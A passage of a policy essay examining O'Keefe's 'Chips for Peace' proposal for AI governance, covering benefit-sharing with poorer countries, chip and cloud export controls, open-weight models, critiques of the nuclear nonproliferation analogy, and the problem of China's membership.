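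*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities. Nonproliferation is therefore part of benefit-sharing in this framework, whereas O'Keefe treats the two separately. Adan and colleagues also ask what a country needs in place before it can use AI.

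*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on a workshop held in Oxford before India's AI summit of February 2026. It proposes public AI infrastructure modelled on India's digital payments system. A first hub, using Indian supercomputers, could host multilingual models, give partner countries computing credits and train their officials and developers. The paper also suggests an approach from medicine, where patent pools and cheaper licences helped poorer countries obtain life-saving drugs.

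The workshop's organisers also wanted the summit's signatories to commit to open-weight models. This would give recipients independence, since nobody can withdraw a model they have already downloaded. Because such a release can't be reversed, it would suit Chips for Peace only where testers had found no dangerous capabilities. The summit ended with the New Delhi Declaration, which 86 countries including the United States and China endorsed. Its premise, according to The National (2026), is that humanity must share AI equitably instead of leaving it concentrated in a few hands. This principle is too broad to settle who pays for the sharing.

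### Dependence on the provider

O'Keefe replied to the charge of technological neocolonialism in part by calling the present course unjust. He also conceded to Frazier that rules against global risks could become an excuse for economic protectionism "or worse", and that the scheme would run a huge risk of injustice without generous sharing. He added that lax regulation has its own dangers for poorer countries, whose governments may be less able to guard against AI's harms.

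If the risks are real, this is a decent argument for compensation. It is a weaker answer to the objection about control, because a country can receive generous help and still have no say over the technology. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect sharing on its current path to reinforce American and Chinese power. They cite global health, where countries that supplied genetic material for research usually did not receive a share of the resulting products. They would prefer that states with their own bargaining power set the terms, and suggest India, which was then OpenAI's second-largest market. Recipients would need similar leverage to be in the driver's seat, as O'Keefe proposes, because without it they could only ask for better terms.

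Providers could also go back on their promises. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around shared AI could end up more vulnerable than if nobody had offered it. A provider might attach conditions from the start, such as exclusive use of its cloud services, or wait until hospitals and ministries relied on its models and then threaten to cut them off. It could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then present easing the restriction as a benefit.

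The earlier example shows how much more providers could demand. The state receives 10 a year and could get 5 elsewhere, so it will stay as long as providers ask for less than 5 a year in return. Providers that start by asking for 3 can therefore raise their demand to almost 5. If switching suppliers would leave the state with nothing for the first year, leaving is worth only 20 over five years, and providers can demand almost 6 a year. Revocable access solves O'Keefe's defection problem, but it also lets providers raise their demands in this way.

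ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a policy paper addressed to the G7, describes access to AI as "fragile and reversible" because a few providers can withdraw it. It recommends jointly governed infrastructure, binding access rights and continuity clauses to keep services running during a dispute. Such guarantees would make O'Keefe's offer more credible, but an unconditional guarantee would remove the threat of expulsion. A workable compromise might protect a state's access while it complied, let the members collectively decide whether it had, and give it time to move essential services if they ruled against it. The United States would still have to accept a decision it could not make alone.

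### Current American and Chinese offers

In 2024 the Biden administration's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. For comparison, Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for a single training run could cost as much as $1 billion by 2027.

The Trump administration has emphasised sales. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for foreign markets. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Cheap finance gives the recipients some benefit, but they are customers, and the companies propose which countries to approach. The programme has no equivalent of the duty to contribute that O'Keefe proposes.

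China made "shared benefits" one of the three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and promised to help developing countries with infrastructure, products and services. Its planned World AI Cooperation Organization is closer in form to what O'Keefe proposed than the American programme is, because it would be a standing body that other governments could join. States can also download Chinese open-weight models for free.

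All of this, along with the American programme, makes staying outside Chips for Peace more attractive. A government that can buy American chips and models on favourable terms through the programme has less reason to accept inspections in return for them.

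## Keeping chips and dangerous models from non-members, and deciding who may join

Under the nonproliferation commitment, members would act together to make it less likely that a state outside the agreement could develop, buy, steal or otherwise gain access to a high-risk frontier model, except on conditions the members had set jointly. O'Keefe bases this commitment on chips because they are physical and scarce, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. He told Frazier that the people who know the algorithms also move between employers.

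### The supply chain in 2024 and since

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers prefer. When O'Keefe wrote, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and its only major competitors were Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the chips' very fine circuits onto silicon. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain hold key intellectual property or produce other inputs.

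ASML's monopoly matters more to O'Keefe's proposal than the allies' share of the supply chain's value, which he put at over 90 percent. That share means the allies earn most of the money, but to exclude outsiders they need to control a step that outsiders cannot replace, and one such step is enough. As evidence that ASML is hard to replace, he cited Japanese firms, which were good at making the previous generation of machines and helped develop the new one, but still failed to build it. He also told Frazier that China had unexpectedly made fairly advanced chips on older machines, and he would not call the allies' lead extremely stable.

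China has since challenged this lead. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced a working chip. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Beijing's import licences limit foreign competition, so this dominance does not show that Chinese chips match Nvidia's. O'Keefe's figures still broadly describe who makes the best chips, but they are now less useful for judging what foreign technology China can do without.

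### Securing weights and widening export controls

O'Keefe would have members rely mainly on export controls, which already cover chips and the machines that make them. He would extend these controls to large amounts of cloud computing, because a company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country, and to the weights of models known to pose a large risk. Because a thief who copies a model's weights doesn't need the chips used to train it, he would also have members impose cybersecurity requirements on anyone who holds a frontier model. He mentions on-chip mechanisms as a more speculative tool.

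O'Keefe writes that the agreement could at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export restrictions against the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and works by consensus, so its members would have difficulty agreeing to deny anyone chips. He expects that as cooperation became more important, the allies would want formal procedures to restrain their more powerful partners, which in practice means the United States.

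O'Keefe put benefit-sharing ahead of nonproliferation to answer the charge of neocolonialism, but an agreement that began as a new COCOM would deny technology first and share it later. Governments in the Global South would have some reason to doubt that the sharing would follow.

### American controls since January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, came closest to O'Keefe's design. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on closed model weights, which developers keep private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule also aimed to make the most advanced American models, and the large clusters of chips needed to train them, available to destinations willing to accept certain safety and security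 conditions. This is recognisably the exchange O'Keefe proposes, except that the United States set the conditions alone.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026).

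In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its rules on selling certain chips directly to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for these chips and began to judge applications case by case. But in July a senior US official told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200, one of its most powerful chips, had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. China then let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries. James says the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips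 to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Renting was the larger gap in the export rules, because BIS had held since 2009 that they did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that it could not have shipped home. BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, but the requirement did not cover renting out time on chips.

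A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Exporters need a licence if they know advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in American export law. That is about 760 H200s by Nvidia's published specifications, far fewer than frontier training takes. Operators must also count linked data centres together, so they cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings.

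The rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, which the department considers less of a threat to national security. Some of those companies also develop AI, so enforcement will depend on knowing what the chips are used for as well as who rents them.

The same rule removes the export category for model weights. O'Keefe wanted controls to cover both cloud computing and dangerous weights. The United States now restricts cloud computing but has abandoned its weight controls, which it never enforced.

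Chips still reach China through smuggling as well as by legal routes. The November rule names Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as places from which chips are more likely to be diverted to China, and shipments there now need a licence unless they go to American companies. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under scrutiny for possibly diverting chips illegally, though it says it complies with all the rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had favoured putting it on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. According to AsiaOne, President Trump called both views acceptable and described one as friendlier to China. Allies in a new COCOM would have trouble coordinating with the United States if it had not settled its own policy.

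### Open-weight models and distillation

Export controls on model weights can work only while the developer keeps the weights private. Members of Chips for Peace would have no authority over a Chinese company that published its model's weights. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are only some months behind the best closed ones.

Such a short gap does not prove that chip controls failed, since nobody can observe how advanced Chinese developers would be if they had been able to buy chips freely. Comparisons between models also measure what one copy can do, while chips determine how many copies a country can run at once. A country short of chips may have a nearly equal model but be unable to offer it to its whole economy or run thousands of agents on a research problem.

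Limiting the number of copies is less reassuring when the concern is catastrophic misuse, O'Keefe's main worry, because an attacker seeking help with a pathogen needs only one copy. If a closed model becomes able to give that help in January and an open-weight model matches it in April, nonproliferation has delayed access by three months.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can help keep the gap short. American developers, including Anthropic, have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of those companies' progress comes from distillation and how much from their own research.

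Distillation also makes online access a riskier benefit to share than it seemed. A state that leaves after collecting enough of a model's answers could use them to train its own model. Providers can watch for bulk collection, but it becomes harder to distinguish from heavy ordinary use as they allow more access.

### Whether chips can do the work of uranium

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations reject the approach. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but they argue that chips do not, because smugglers move them, Chinese firms can learn to make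 them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. In their view, export controls delay the target but also give it a reason to develop substitutes, and governments have to decide how to use the delay.

O'Keefe concedes much of this. He calls the comparison with highly enriched uranium imperfect and acknowledges China's drive for an independent chip industry. The comparison still has some merit. Uranium ore is fairly common, and weapons material is scarce because enrichment is difficult, though Pakistan and others eventually mastered it. Both nuclear and chip controls therefore depend on a manufacturing bottleneck that a determined state can overcome. They differ in how quickly a state can do so and how useful a second-best product is in the meantime.

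Kahn and Horowitz have the stronger argument on that last point. They write that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI's value rises gradually with performance. If open-weight models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces, governments will have less reason to stockpile controlled chips and less to fear from losing access to them. Kahn and Horowitz would rather work through standards bodies and existing regulators, on the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such bodies could take on much of O'Keefe's safety commitment, but they would have little power over a state that refused to take part.

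In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner recommends planning for the spread of dangerous capabilities. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which societies can use to strengthen their defences. She considers this approach more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation. The two approaches are more compatible than her title suggests, since export controls and secure weights could lengthen the buffer. But O'Keefe's essay has no plan for using this time, such as better screening of DNA orders or faster fixes for software flaws, which is a serious omission when the buffer is a few months long.

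Hatz and her co-author argue that the bargain behind Atoms for Peace is hard to apply to AI. That program could offer peaceful technology while restricting weapons, but AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent, and reliably verifying that an advanced system is safe is very difficult. Intense competition also makes it hard for the leading states to promise credibly that they will put safety first. Denying rivals chips could repeat Cold War dynamics, deepening divisions and perhaps provoking an AI arms race.

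They suggest a form of nonproliferation that focuses on dangerous capabilities, and give "if-then commitments" as an example. Developers would face restrictions only if tests detected a capability that the parties had agreed on in advance, such as meaningful help with a biological weapon. A rival could accept such terms more easily than a chip embargo, because they would bind everyone equally and impose no limits until someone's model showed such a capability.

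O'Keefe's safety commitment already works much like an if-then commitment, since it regulates only models with dangerous capabilities. The two approaches differ mainly over non-members. An if-then commitment does not by itself penalise a state that refuses to test its models or ignores the results, and withholding chips is one of the few penalties available. If-then commitments could supply the content of the common safety rules, but they would not replace the means of enforcing them.

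### Membership and the problem of China

O'Keefe puts America's democratic allies in Asia and Europe at the core because together they can exclude others from the chip supply chain. He would open membership to most states willing to accept all of the agreement's commitments, but he doesn't settle whether it should be limited to democracies. He notes that China has shown some initial willingness to prevent AI competition from causing a global catastrophe. He concedes that if China built an independent chip industry, the agreement would be much weaker unless China joined.

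The concession is important, though it comes near the end of the essay. A self-sufficient China could train frontier models under whatever rules it liked and sell chips to any state that the members had expelled. Admitting China would solve the first problem only if it complied with the members' rules. Expulsion, the usual penalty, would no longer work because China would lose little by it. To secure China's compliance, members would then depend on a shared fear of catastrophe and on whatever else they could offer.

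Some arguments favor approaching China sooner, while it still values access to the best chips. The JOLT Digest commentary warns that excluded states might become independent in chips and AI and then form rival coalitions. It recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded. China is the obvious case, although the commentary also presents an early American move as a way to stop China from building its own alliance. By inviting China early, members would also strengthen the state most able to leave.

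O'Keefe does not discuss the practical difficulty of admitting Taiwan. Taiwan makes most of the chips, so the agreement could hardly work without it, but China opposes its membership of organisations for sovereign states. The World Trade Organization admitted both China and Taiwan by letting Taiwan join as a separate customs territory, and Chips for Peace would probably need a similar arrangement.

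By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead from the beginning, as the first members of its executive council. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Even a pause by both countries would need global enforcement, because the next-closest developer would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years.

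Their agreement would also prohibit far more than O'Keefe's proposal. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order and less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The coalition would restrict some AI research as well, because better algorithms could make up for limited access to chips.

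Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up America's lead and that the political will for it does not exist, but it directly addresses the weakness O'Keefe concedes. If two rivals can both build frontier systems, they have to persuade each other to stop, and each would need to verify for itself that the other had complied. O'Keefe's plan is easier to start because allies already cooperate on export controls, but it becomes less useful as China catches up.

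Nuclear history offers some support for both positions. Hatz's review cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In their account, the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. An agreement the United States leads from a position of strength may look to China much like the Baruch Plan. But waiting for mutual vulnerability could mean waiting until both sides have the systems O'Keefe hopes to control.

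The review also notes the criticism that clubs of technologically advanced states can create or worsen global inequality, as critics have said of the nuclear regime. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu et al., 2024), one source of that criticism, nonetheless argues that nonproliferation may be the necessary foundation for governing AI. Its version, "NPT+", combines limits on who has the technology with norms for its use. The paper finds no other multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent for powerful military technologies, but warns that nonproliferation may work less well for AI than it did for nuclear weapons.

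Hatz defends comparing AI with nuclear technology against critics who dwell on the differences. People can use the comparison to find concepts, avoid approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the technologies are not alike. They can also learn from discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a fair defence of the research, but it helps O'Keefe only partly, because he borrows a working mechanism, control of a scarce input, that requires chips to resemble enriched uranium in at least one respect.

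### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the coalition that most resembles O'Keefe's core group. The United States launched it in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore. Its members aim to secure the technology supply chain, from critical minerals through chips to data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

Pax Silica covers only part of nonproliferation, one of the three commitments in Chips for Peace. It coordinates the states that supply the hardware, but it sets no safety standards for frontier models and creates no duty to share AI's benefits with poorer countries. States have a commercial reason to join, because members can hope for investment and a place in American supply chains, but membership requires nothing of their AI developers.

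Membership also does not protect a partner from US government decisions. Singapore helped to found the coalition, but less than a year later the United States put it on the list of five countries that need licences for advanced chips, while exempting American companies operating data centres there.
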